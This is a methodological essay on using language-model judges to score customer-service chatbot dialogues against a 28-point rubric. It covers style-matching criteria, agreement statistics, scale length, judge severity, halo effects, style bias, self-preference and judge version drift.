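Ideally the agent would switch to the customer's first language. Balaji, Roy and Lassar found in *Language divergence in service encounters* that bank customers served in their second language thought the provider less responsive, which made them less likely to recommend it. Gao and colleagues' agent can't switch, because its prompt allows only English, except for the names of dishes and restaurants. The judge shouldn't deduct points for a limit the company imposed.

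A dialect can signal who someone is as well as where they come from. De Bigontina describes a study of an American student fraternity in which members chose between "-ing" and the more casual "-in'" partly to project authority or solidarity. An agent that adopts a customer's dialect implies a shared background it doesn't have, and the customer may feel mocked.

In *Speak my language or look like me?*, Azab and Clark (2017) found that the effect of the provider's language on bilingual customers after a service failure depended on the ethnicity of both the customer and the provider. Their experiment was about choosing a language, so it doesn't directly show how people react to an imitated dialect. Still, the risk of imitating a dialect seems large compared with the benefit, since an agent can be relaxed and friendly without doing so.

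A short but polite reply suits a blunt customer. In one of the published conversations, a blunt, impatient customer demands a refund and calls the situation ridiculous. The agent stays polite throughout, and the conversation still scored 26 out of 28. The judge therefore took off at most 2 points for the difference in tone, and perhaps none. As with content novelty, it may not have applied the level descriptions literally.

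### Which features to match and which to keep constant

A better criterion would tell the judge what to do with each feature.

| Feature | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| Formality | The agent should match it within the limits of polite service. Plain language takes priority if the customer seems to be writing in a second language. |
| Vocabulary | The agent should use the customer's everyday words for the order and the problem. |
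| Emoji | The agent may use a friendly emoji if the customer has done so first. |
| Emotional tone | The agent should acknowledge the customer's feelings and stay calm and courteous. |
| Dialect, spelling and grammar | The agent should use clear standard language. |
| Length | The judge should ignore it here. |

Length matters to customers, but conciseness and the two complexity criteria already penalise overlong replies. The three levels could then read as follows.

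| Level | Level description |
|---|---|
| 2 | The agent matches the customer's formality and everyday vocabulary as instructed. Every reply is calm, courteous and clear. |
| 1 | Every reply is calm, courteous and clear, but the agent is noticeably stiffer or chattier than the customer, or replaces the customer's words with company jargon. |
| 0 | In at least one reply, the agent copies an insult, a language mistake or a dialect, is curt or sarcastic, or writes in a way that this customer would struggle to understand. |

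The four better replies above would now score 2, and the four complete matches would score 0. If a customer sends only a photo or a couple of words, the judge should mark the criterion as not applicable, as Rahman and colleagues' rubric allows.

A company can test the new criterion by writing the same complaint in several styles, such as formal English, slang, a regional dialect and a learner's English. The agent's formality may vary between versions, but its courtesy and its decision about the voucher should stay the same. People who speak the dialect or learned English later in life should rate some of the replies, because they can judge better than a model whether a reply sounds respectful.

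## What a middle level does to agreement between judges and people

Every criterion in the 28-point rubric has a middle level. This level lets a judge separate a slightly vague promise from a false one, but it also adds a second boundary on which the judge and a person can disagree. How much this lowers agreement depends partly on how one measures it.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a person and a judge each score the same 100 dialogues on two criteria, question focus (2.2) and user knowledge level adaptation (7.2). The table gives invented counts of the dialogues that received each pair of scores.

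| Person's score | Focus: judge gives 0 | Focus: judge gives 1 | Focus: judge gives 2 | Knowledge: judge gives 0 | Knowledge: judge gives 1 | Knowledge: judge gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 28 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 1 | 4 | 90 |

The judge missed all five dialogues that the person marked down for knowledge, and it marked down five others instead. Raw agreement, the share of dialogues with identical scores, is still higher for knowledge (90%) than for focus (76%), so higher raw agreement does not necessarily mean that the judge is better at scoring knowledge.

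Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For focus, both raters score 30% of dialogues as 0, 40% as 1 and 30% as 2. If they scored at random in these proportions, they would agree on 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 34% of dialogues. They actually agree on 76%, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.34) / 0.66, or 0.64. For knowledge, both score 95% of dialogues as 2 and would agree about 90.4% of the time by chance. Kappa is −0.04, so their agreement is slightly below chance.

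Weighted kappa also takes account of the size of each disagreement. In its most common form,

weighted κ = 1 − (observed average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance),

so confusing a 0 with a 2 counts four times as much as confusing a 1 with a 2. For focus, all the errors are one level apart, and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.24/1.20 = 0.80. For knowledge it is −0.05.

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each level. For a score of 1, for example, precision is the share of the judge's 1s that the person also scored 1, and recall is the share of the person's 1s that the judge also scored 1. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For focus, the F1 values for the three levels are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.77. For knowledge they are 0, 0 and 0.95, so macro F1 is only 0.32 despite the 90% raw agreement.

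The 28-point rubric probably produces scores as lopsided as those for knowledge. Gao and colleagues' best agent lost an average of 0.57 of the 28 points across fourteen criteria with the harder customers, so at most about 4% of its scores were below 2. A person who gave 2s at random, but as often as the judge did, would match the judge on at least 92% of scores. The 91.8% exact agreement in *Agent-ValueBench*, which used the same 0-to-2 scale, is likewise hard to interpret on its own.

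### Two levels against three

Model judges agreed with people much less on three levels than on two in one test of research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, had nine people and three model judges decide whether 303 reports satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy criteria written for each task. Macro F1 between judges and people was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. The researchers conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity without making the scores better at distinguishing reports.

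However, the two-level figures seem to be recalculated from three-level verdicts. The researchers counted every "partially satisfied" verdict as "not satisfied", and the only judge prompt they print has three levels. Merging levels can't create new disagreements, so raw agreement could not have fallen. The improvement shows that judges and people often disagreed about whether a report deserved partial credit or none, but not how well a judge would do with only two levels, because it would then have to decide whether each half-met criterion counts as satisfied.

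Part of the drop occurs because adding a third level lowers the macro F1 of random guessing from about 0.50 to about 0.33 when the levels are equally common. The same baselines apply when some levels are rare, as long as the guesser uses each level as often as people do. Each level's F1 then equals its share of the labels, and the shares add up to 1.

Averaged over all judges and research agents, macro F1 was 0.730 with two levels and 0.545 with three. The judges covered 46% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement with two levels, and 32% with three. Adjusting for guessing this way shrinks the gap between two and three levels from 19 points to 14, so the fact that guessing is easier with two levels explains some of the drop but not most of it.

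The middle level was also fairly rare, although it carries a third of the weight in macro F1. Merging lowered the research agents' overall scores by 6 to 8 percentage points. Each "partially satisfied" verdict loses half of its criterion's points when merged, so those verdicts probably covered only about 12% to 16% of the available points.

Reducing a 0/1/2 criterion to two levels means counting a 1 as either a 0 or a 2. Counting it as a 0, as Sharma and colleagues did, makes the criterion a check for faultless replies, while counting it as a 2 makes it a check for serious failures. The second is more useful for promise boundary control because it separates false guarantees from slight vagueness.

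### Tests of longer scales

Other researchers' results favour scales that end at 5, but none of their tests directly compared such a scale with a three-level one. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical and falls as differences between raters grow relative to differences between items. The correlation was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100.

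Raters could give fractions such as 3.7 on every scale, so the experiment tests the range of the scale, not how many levels it has. The best range also depended on the task. For open-ended chatbot answers, the closest of the six tasks to customer service, 0–10 did better than 0–5 (0.570 against 0.517).

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots misuse stored facts about their users. They chose a five-level scale for two kinds of harm after comparing scales with five to ten levels. Exact agreement among three model judges on 30 samples was 40% with five levels and 13% with ten. The comparison involved no people, and exact matches become rarer by chance alone as levels are added.

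Pulipaka and colleagues used only three levels for a third quality, whether the chatbot used relevant facts when it should, because they found finer distinctions difficult to validate. Their judge matched the median human score on 80% of 40 samples, compared with 56% of 50 samples for one of the five-level scales. But weighted kappa was slightly lower with three levels, at 0.62 compared with 0.69. Each scale measured a different quality, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of levels.

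A later check is more informative because it uses the same scores both on a five-point scale and as two categories. A person scored about 50 samples of each harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers then grouped the scores into acceptable (1 or 2) and failed (3 to 5).

| Harm | Exact agreement, five levels | Exact agreement, two levels | Weighted kappa, five levels | Weighted kappa, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
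| Irrelevant personal facts in an answer | 54% | 79% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Undue agreement with the user's beliefs | 54% | 78% | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Merging five levels into two raised exact agreement by about 25 points but lowered weighted kappa, because the merged scale no longer credits the judge for telling mild cases from severe ones. With two levels, every error is the same size, so weighted kappa equals Cohen's kappa. The higher exact agreement doesn't prove that two levels are better. The lower weighted kappa doesn't prove that five are better either, because weighted kappa tends to be higher on longer scales.

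A middle level adds little if the judge doesn't use it. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash score 100 chatbot conversations on several criteria. On the four criteria with four ordered levels, the judge matched the reference score in 38% to 58% of cases and was within one level in 85% to 93%. Of the 28 replies with the reference label "somewhat satisfied", the judge labelled 27 "very satisfied" and none "somewhat satisfied". It gave "somewhat satisfied" to eight other replies, all of which should have been "somewhat dissatisfied". General leniency may explain some of this. Weighted kappa for satisfaction was still 0.65 because most errors were off by one level, so a respectable weighted kappa can hide a level that the judge never gets right.

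These results may not carry over to a 0/1/2 scale, because a model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, each conversation had only one reply, and the scales had two middle levels instead of one. If they do carry over, the judge could hide large differences between agents. Suppose one agent deserves a 1 in every conversation and another deserves a 2, but the judge raises 90% of the 1s to 2. The agents would average 1.9 and 2.0, so a real difference of one point per criterion would shrink to 0.1.

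### What level descriptions do

Descriptions of the middle levels of a scoring scale may matter less than one would expect. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 score answers to varied tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the scoring criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.67 to 0.59, and also removing the reference answer lowered it to 0.49. The correlation was highest when the prompt described only levels 1 and 5, although the researchers found little difference between that and describing all five.

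The finding doesn't justify deleting the description of a 1 on a 0/1/2 scale. For content novelty, the rubric would still define a copied reply as a 0 and an entirely new one as a 2, but the judge would have no guidance on whether three reused phrases deserve a 0 or a 1. The finding does suggest that a vague middle description adds little. For example, the 28-point rubric gives 1 point for "a moderate match" with the customer's style, which is hardly more informative than no description.

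When Sharma and colleagues removed the short examples from their criteria, macro F1 fell by 1 to 4 points. When they had a model expand each criterion to about 100 words, with extra detail and examples, it fell by 15 to 22 points. They suspect the additions shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria.

Item response theory, which test designers use to study exam questions, gives a more exact account of the boundaries. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to judges. The probability that a judge gives a score of at least k is

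P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ))).

Here θ is the quality of the dialogue, and α is how sharply the judge's scores change with quality. Each threshold βₖ is the quality at which the judge is as likely to give a score of at least k as one below k. A criterion scored 0, 1 or 2 has two thresholds, and the probability of a 1 is the probability of at least 1 minus the probability of a 2.

A judge will therefore rarely give a 1 if its two thresholds are close together. With α = 1 and thresholds one unit apart, a dialogue exactly halfway between them has a 24% chance of scoring 1, a 38% chance of scoring 0 and a 38% chance of scoring 2. With thresholds four units apart, the chance of a 1 rises to 76%. In this model, a better description of level 1 makes the judge use it more reliably only by moving the thresholds apart or making the judge more sensitive to quality.

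Choi and colleagues also note that some judges leave part of the scale unused. If a judge never gives a 0, its scores show only one threshold, so the criterion has two levels in practice, however many the rubric defines. The method could be applied directly to the 28-point rubric, since the researchers' data include three dialogue qualities with three levels each. They recommend first checking that a judge's measurements stay consistent after trivial changes to the prompt, such as typing errors and extra line breaks, and comparing the judge with people only if it passes.

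### Consistent judges can be wrong

A company can compare a judge's scores with the same judge's scores from another run, with other judges' scores or with people's scores. Only the comparison with people shows whether the scores mean what people would think they mean.

Yamauchi and colleagues measured both repeatability and agreement with people. Five repeated scores from GPT-4o had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 (alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, corrected for chance). Without the scoring criteria and the model answer, alpha was still 0.90, but the correlation with people's scores fell by more than a quarter.

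Making a judge repeatable can reduce its agreement with people. When GPT-4o always chose its most likely output, its scores were the same every time, and their correlation with people's scores was 0.64. When Yamauchi and colleagues let the output vary and averaged five scores, the correlation was 0.67. Averaging preserves uncertainty between scores, so 1, 1, 2, 1 and 2 become 1.4 instead of 1.

Repeatability varies widely between models. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran five judges three times on a sample of rated dialogues. Two runs gave different scores in 0.2% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5% for GPT-6 Luna. The researchers had set Haiku to vary its output as little as possible, so its low figure is weak evidence of how well it judges.

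Han and Kim's main experiment, in October 2026, tested whether clearer rubrics improve agreement. The five judges, from three companies, scored a development sample, and Han and Kim identified the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, then rewrote those clauses and added examples where suitable ones existed. For a control version, it made the same kind of edits to an equal number of other clauses. Human scores were not used to choose or edit the clauses.

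On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, while the control edits hardly changed it. Agreement with experts did not detectably improve (estimated change in rank correlation −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On dialogues and medical conversations, neither kind of agreement changed enough to count as an effect under the rules set in advance. On all three datasets, the control edits led to slightly better agreement with people than the targeted ones, but these differences could be due to chance.

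For example, suppose that in the soup conversation, three of five judges treat a reminder about the missing photo as "old information" and deduct a point, while the other two don't. If the editor rewrites the clause so that every reminder loses a point, all five judges will agree. But if people think the reminder is helpful, the two judges that were right will now be wrong. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, and using human scores or the original instructions given to people to decide what those clauses should mean.

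The control version and the advance plan make this fairly strong evidence against using consensus among judges as the goal. It is weaker evidence that clarification never helps, because the experiment covered a single round of edits, three of the five judges came from the same company as the editor, and the researchers did not test whether any effect on human agreement was small enough to ignore. The result fits the gap that Mukherjee and colleagues found between consensus among judges and agreement with people.

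Han and Kim's preliminary checks also found a simpler problem. One criterion was met only if the chatbot asked no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply broke this rule, then marked the criterion as met. Identity declaration avoidance (1.1) in the 28-point rubric carries a similar risk, because the agent earns points by not doing something. Wording such as "Give 0 if the agent claims to be human" makes this mistake less likely than a criterion name containing "avoidance" alone.

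### Testing a 0/1/2 criterion

The test needs dialogues at every level, and a random sample seldom contains enough of each. If 4% of dialogues deserve less than a 2, a company would have to read about 1,250 to find 50 of them. It can instead search for chats that ended badly or add faults to good ones. Picking dialogues by the judge's scores alone would leave out those whose faults the judge misses.

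The number of dialogues needed depends on how precise the estimate must be. For a proportion p measured on n dialogues, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For example, if the judge correctly identifies 80% of the dialogues that people placed at a given level, p is 0.8.

| Dialogues at that level | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 |
| 50 | ±11 |
| 100 | ±8 |
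| 200 | ±6 |

Fifty dialogues at each level, or 150 in total, is a sensible minimum. With fewer, the estimate is imprecise even when agreement is high. The 80% agreement that Pulipaka and colleagues found on 40 samples could reflect a true figure anywhere from about 65% to 90%. The company needs another 50 or so dialogues to improve the wording, which makes about 200 for each criterion. The same dialogues can serve several criteria if they contain enough faults of each kind.

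The test then has five steps:

1. Two people score every dialogue independently and note their reasons. If their weighted kappa is low, the designer revises the criterion before testing any judge. For the final comparison, the two people discuss their disagreements and settle on one score.
2. The judge scores each dialogue at least three times, and the company records how often the score changes.
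3. The company compares the judge with each person separately, then compares the two people with each other. The report should include the full table of score pairs as well as weighted kappa and the recall for each level.
4. The designer looks closely at level 1. If the two people can't agree on it, the criterion should have two levels. If they agree but the judge rarely finds it, the designer rewrites the descriptions using the 50 development dialogues and the people's reasons, then repeats steps 2 and 3 on the other 150.
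5. The judge also scores the 150 dialogues with a true two-level version of the criterion. The company merges the three-level scores and the people's scores into the same two levels and counts the dialogues that only one version gets right. If there are 30 of these, one version must be right on at least 21 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The fifth step makes the comparison missing from Sharma and colleagues' work. A two-level version that does better in this comparison may still be worse for comparing agents if people care about the difference between a minor fault and no fault.

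Finally, the company has to adjust the results for how rare faults are in real conversations. Suppose the judge marks down 80% of faulty dialogues and 5% of good ones, which would look good in a test with equal numbers at each level. Among 1,000 live dialogues, 40 of them faulty, it would mark down 32 faulty ones and 48 good ones, so most of its low scores would be mistakes.

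## Systematic errors when one model scores many criteria

Random errors in a judge's scores tend to cancel out over repeated runs, but errors in one direction don't. If a dialogue deserves 22 of 28 points and a judge gives it 18, 18 and 19, more runs will still average about 18.

Sunkavalli (2026) measured both kinds of error in *LLM Judges as Raters*, and set the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting any data. Twelve models from four companies each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on five skills worth 1,000 points in total. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays.

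| Source of variation in the Brazilian scores | Share | Can repeated runs reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and topics | 60.2% | No, and they shouldn't |
| Differences in severity between judges | 16.7% | No |
| Judges' disagreements about particular essays or topics | 15.3% | No |
| Changes in the same judge's score between runs | 7.8% | Yes |

These shares may differ for service dialogues. If the agents in a test are about equally good, the first share will be smaller and the judge's errors will matter more.

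### Severity and leniency

Severity is a judge's general tendency to give lower scores than other judges, and leniency is the opposite. Level descriptions allow both. If "minor repetition" earns 1 point, one judge may deduct a point for a single reused phrase while another overlooks five. In the item response model described earlier, the severe judge has higher thresholds.

In Sunkavalli's audit, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human marks on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a difference of 219 points. The same share of a 28-point scale would be about 6 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of Gao and colleagues' ten agents. Yet the judges' correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant offset doesn't change a correlation. The human marks came from websites that correct practice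 essays, so it is uncertain exactly how harsh or lenient each judge is, but this doesn't affect the 219-point difference.

On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest of the eleven judges' averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Eleven judges will usually cover a wider range than two people, but the standard deviation, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times as large for the judges.

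Severity does the most harm when a company uses a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed according to the human marks but failed according to Amazon's Nova Lite. If one judge scores every agent, a constant offset cancels out in the comparison, but the offset can vary with quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, all eleven judges were, relative to people, harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, which would shrink the gaps between agents. The third set had no such pattern, and the fourth had the opposite.

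Other studies found that judges were sometimes more lenient than people and sometimes harsher. In *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), judges passed 55.6% to 62.9% of rubric items on legal tasks, while people passed 47.1%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on seven datasets with ordered levels, four of them dialogues. On six of the seven, all three models gave lower average scores than people did. For English learners' essays, people put 36.3% of scores in the top two of five levels, but no language-model judge put more than 4.2% there.

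*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that judges can be stricter than people. Human experts passed 73.8% of rubric items for one model's research plans and 79.8% for another's, because they accepted items that a plan covered imperfectly. The judges could pass an item only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines. Under this rule, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 24.1% of items for reference plans that a model had summarised from published papers. People didn't score those plans, so the figures don't directly measure the gap between judges and people.

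The direction varies because severity depends on more than the judge:

- **The people.** Experts who accept imperfect answers make the same judge look severe, and strict experts make it look lenient.
- **Unwritten conventions.** Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that their human raters followed rules of thumb that were missing from the judges' rubric. They formed this explanation after seeing the errors and have not tested it.
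- **The prompt.** Goel and colleagues found that smaller models were often too lenient until the prompt told them to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it.
- **The form of the rubric.** When Sunkavalli replaced five separate scores with a single overall score for the same essays, severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks, depending on the judge.

A company therefore has to have people score a sample of its own dialogues, then adjust the model's scores by the average difference, rather than look up a figure for the model's severity and apply it to its own rubric. In Sunkavalli's tests, this adjustment reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays and 160 with a hundred. For Nova Lite, wrongly failed essays fell from 56% to 10%, but wrongly passed ones rose from 1% to 16%. The adjustment improves averages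 much more than individual scores, so a company shouldn't use it to decide whether a single conversation was acceptable.

Chen and colleagues tried a weaker remedy, keeping only the rubric items on which several judges usually agreed. Chance-corrected agreement with people rose from 0.60 to 0.74, but some of the judges' leniency remained, since consensus can't correct an error that the judges share.

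Panels of judges have a similar problem. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, a panel's median score was never reliably more accurate than the best single judge's score. On the 84 most confident errors of Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers without writing text, the three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

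### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a general impression of a dialogue influences the scores for separate criteria. For example, a warm apology might raise an agent's score for answering the question. Scoring all fourteen criteria in one call could make this worse, because each score the model writes becomes part of the text it continues. After five 2s in a row, another 2 may be more likely whatever the agent did.

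Scores can also legitimately rise and fall together, because a capable agent does many things well. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, judge severity and the difficulty of each skill. After this adjustment, the five scores still had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the judge.

Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether this is worse than the halo effect in people. The first comparison used Brazilian essays for the judges and English essays for the people, whose average halo figure was 0.15. Sunkavalli then had the judges score two sets of English essays that people had already scored, using the same traits. The judges' medians were 0.19 and 0.37, while the people's figures were 0.36 and 0.47 on one set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. The people's ratings hadn't changed, but analysing them together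 with the judges' scores raised their halo figures. Sunkavalli therefore warns against comparing halo figures from studies with different material or analyses.

Halo makes a total less precise as well as making the separate scores less informative. Suppose a judge's error on each of fourteen criteria has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r. The error in the total then has a standard deviation of

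0.3 × √(14 × (1 + 13r)).

This is 1.1 points if the errors are independent, 2.0 points if r is 0.16 and 2.5 points if r is 0.31.

The last two values of r come from Sunkavalli's test of a remedy, scoring each criterion in a separate call. On 125 essays, this reduced the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. Some halo remained, perhaps because a charming reply can influence every call. The test was not part of the original plan, so it needs repeating.

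Reducing halo doesn't necessarily make scores more accurate. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three language-model judges on nine datasets with one call per criterion, then again eight days later with one call for the whole rubric. Only 4 of the 27 changes in accuracy were statistically significant.

| Judge | Material | Change in accuracy with one call for the whole rubric |
|---|---|---|
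| GPT-5.6 Luna | English learners' essays | +5.9 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | English learners' essays | +6.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Long answers to questions | −5.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Assistant replies | −4.5 points |

The evidence for the two gains is stronger than for the losses, because the gains remained significant after the main correction for 27 comparisons. Both judges also scored the essays less severely when they saw the whole rubric, which may explain the gains. None of the twelve comparisons on the four dialogue datasets showed a significant change, though some were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The researchers measured accuracy rather than halo, so their results don't contradict Sunkavalli's.

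Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests in total but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. On a dataset with ten criteria per dialogue, the cost for Gemini was 2.5 times as high. Separate calls are worth trying if a developer will use the individual scores to decide what to fix. A company can also test for halo by adding a single fault, such as a copied reply, to a good dialogue. The repetition score should fall without lowering the scores for promises and question focus.

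### Style over substance

A judge may rely too much on style, because tone and fluency are visible in the transcript, while checking a claim requires knowledge or careful comparison. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges to compare answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and then overall. Across the models that wrote the answers, overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with style scores, 0.88 with correctness scores and 0.11 with conciseness scores.

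A halo effect could have pulled the style scores towards the overall impression, so these correlations don't prove that style determined the verdicts. The researchers' other experiment is better evidence. They altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with a baseline again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
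| Much shorter text | 63% |
| A sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The changes weren't equally large, because sarcasm affected the whole answer and the factual error only one point in it. A customer might also reasonably mind sarcasm more than a small mistake. But a false promise in a service dialogue is often a single wrong fact in an otherwise pleasant reply, and this judge penalised such errors lightly. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, so applying the figures to current models would require a new test.

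Feuer and colleagues' judges had written criteria, and the problem still occurred. Adding up the scores in a program stops the judge from choosing its own weights, but a friendly tone can still raise the score for promise boundary control. A separate call could list every promise in the dialogue and compare each one with what the agent is allowed to offer, without scoring anything else. This seems likely to help, but none of the studies discussed here tested it.

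Some apparent preferences for style are justified. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) found in *Play Favorites* that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this link practically disappeared once the researchers accounted for human scores, because people also mostly rated the longer answers as better.

### Preference for a model's own outputs

A judge may overrate its own writing because it recognises the text or simply likes the style in which it was trained to write. A high score for itself is not enough to show bias, because its answer may really be better. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore collected human scores for 5,364 answers by nine models and had the same models judge them. Their statistical model is, in simplified form,

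judge's score = offset + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias.

The offset represents how severe or lenient the judge is. Self-bias applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and family bias only when a related model did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges favoured answers from other models in their families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias. The effects were small, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 (roughly half a point out of 28), but similar to the gap between the two best models. The human scores were noisy, so some of the measured bias may reflect real differences in quality.

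Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 newer models with pairs of answers that two other models had scored as practically equal. They measured bias as how often a judge chose its own answer in both possible orders, minus how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers and three showed little bias.

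| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat (Meituan) | 74.1% | 43.4% | +31 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +23 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −23 points |

The baseline corrects for judges that change their choice with the order of the answers, but not for style preferences. A judge that rates bulleted lists highly and also writes them would appear to favour its own answers even if it couldn't recognise them. For a company comparing agents, the cause hardly matters, because the score is too high either way.

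The two studies reached opposite results for Claude models, though they used different versions and methods. A company should therefore measure the bias of the exact version it uses. If it has human scores, it can subtract the estimated bias, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose. If it doesn't, they recommend using judges from several model families, which should reduce favouritism but not the errors that all the judges share.

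Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% by having judges pick the better answer on each of five qualities before giving an overall verdict. If LongCat's bias fell by that proportion, it would still be about 21 points. The method also needs two answers to compare, whereas the 28-point rubric scores one dialogue at a time.

### One model family as agent, customer and judge

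Tests with a simulated customer add another risk. If the agent, the user simulator and the judge come from one family, the same preferences can affect the test in three ways:

- The judge may overrate the agent's replies.
- The simulated customer may report more satisfaction because it likes the same phrasing.
- The agent and the customer may write alike from the start, which would raise the score for style matching without any adaptation by the agent.

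The satisfaction and communication scores would then rise together. A reader might take this as independent confirmation that the agent is good, even though both scores reflect the same preferences. The evidence on family bias makes this plausible, but the studies above didn't test all three roles together.

Comparing two judges can reveal favouritism even if one is harsher than the other. In this invented example, each judge comes from the same model family as one of the agents.

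| Judge | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 26 | 24 |
| Family B | 23 | 23 |

Judge A scores agent A 3 points higher than judge B does, but agent B only 1 point higher. A constant difference in severity can't explain the 2-point difference. It could mean that judge A favours agent A, that judge B favours agent B, or both. A judge from a third family or a sample of human scores can help decide. The company should change the simulator separately, because if it changes the simulator and the judge together, it can't tell which one caused a difference.

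### New versions and other languages

Companies often track scores for months, and a provider may replace the judge during that time. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays and found a statistically significant change in severity in every pair.

| Change of judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) | Same share of 28 points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +1.3 |
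| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.5 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −2.0 |

Claude Sonnet became more lenient and then much more severe across updates, so earlier updates don't predict how the next one will shift scores. When the judge is updated, a chatbot that hasn't changed could appear to improve or decline by several points overnight. All the models ran on one hosting platform, and changes to its software may have contributed to the shifts, but a company's chart of its chatbot's scores would look the same either way.

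The remedy is to keep a fixed set of dialogues and score it with both versions of the judge. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest required about a hundred. A correction using a hundred human-scored essays for each version removed the false 133-point drop almost exactly on average, and individual corrections were usually within 13 points. The company should save the old judge's scores in advance, because providers withdraw models. One of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable during the study.

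The evidence on language is less clear. The severity of individual judges relative to human markers differed between the Brazilian and English essays by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations. But the two collections also had different writers, topics, rubrics and human markers, so language may not be the cause.

Rewording the rubric is a cleaner test because the essays stay the same. The ranking of the judges by severity hardly changed with a new Portuguese wording (rank correlation 0.89) but changed considerably with a new English one (0.56). Even a careful translation of a rubric could therefore change the scores.

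A company that works in several languages should correct for the judge's severity separately in each. To find out whether language itself affects the scores, it could have dialogues professionally translated and ask bilingual people to check that the quality hasn't changed. Until then, a lower average in one language isn't evidence that the agent is worse in that language.

### Possible effects on four criteria

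None of these studies used the identity, repetition, focus and style criteria from the 28-point rubric, so every effect in the table is an inference from their results. A company would need to test each one on its own dialogues.

| Error | Identity (1.1), inferred | Repetition (2.1), inferred | Focus (2.2), inferred | Style matching (3.1), inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity or leniency | A severe judge treats "system" as a clear sign of AI. | A severe judge deducts a point for a second "sorry". | A lenient judge gives 2 for half an answer. | A severe judge deducts a point for any difference in tone. |
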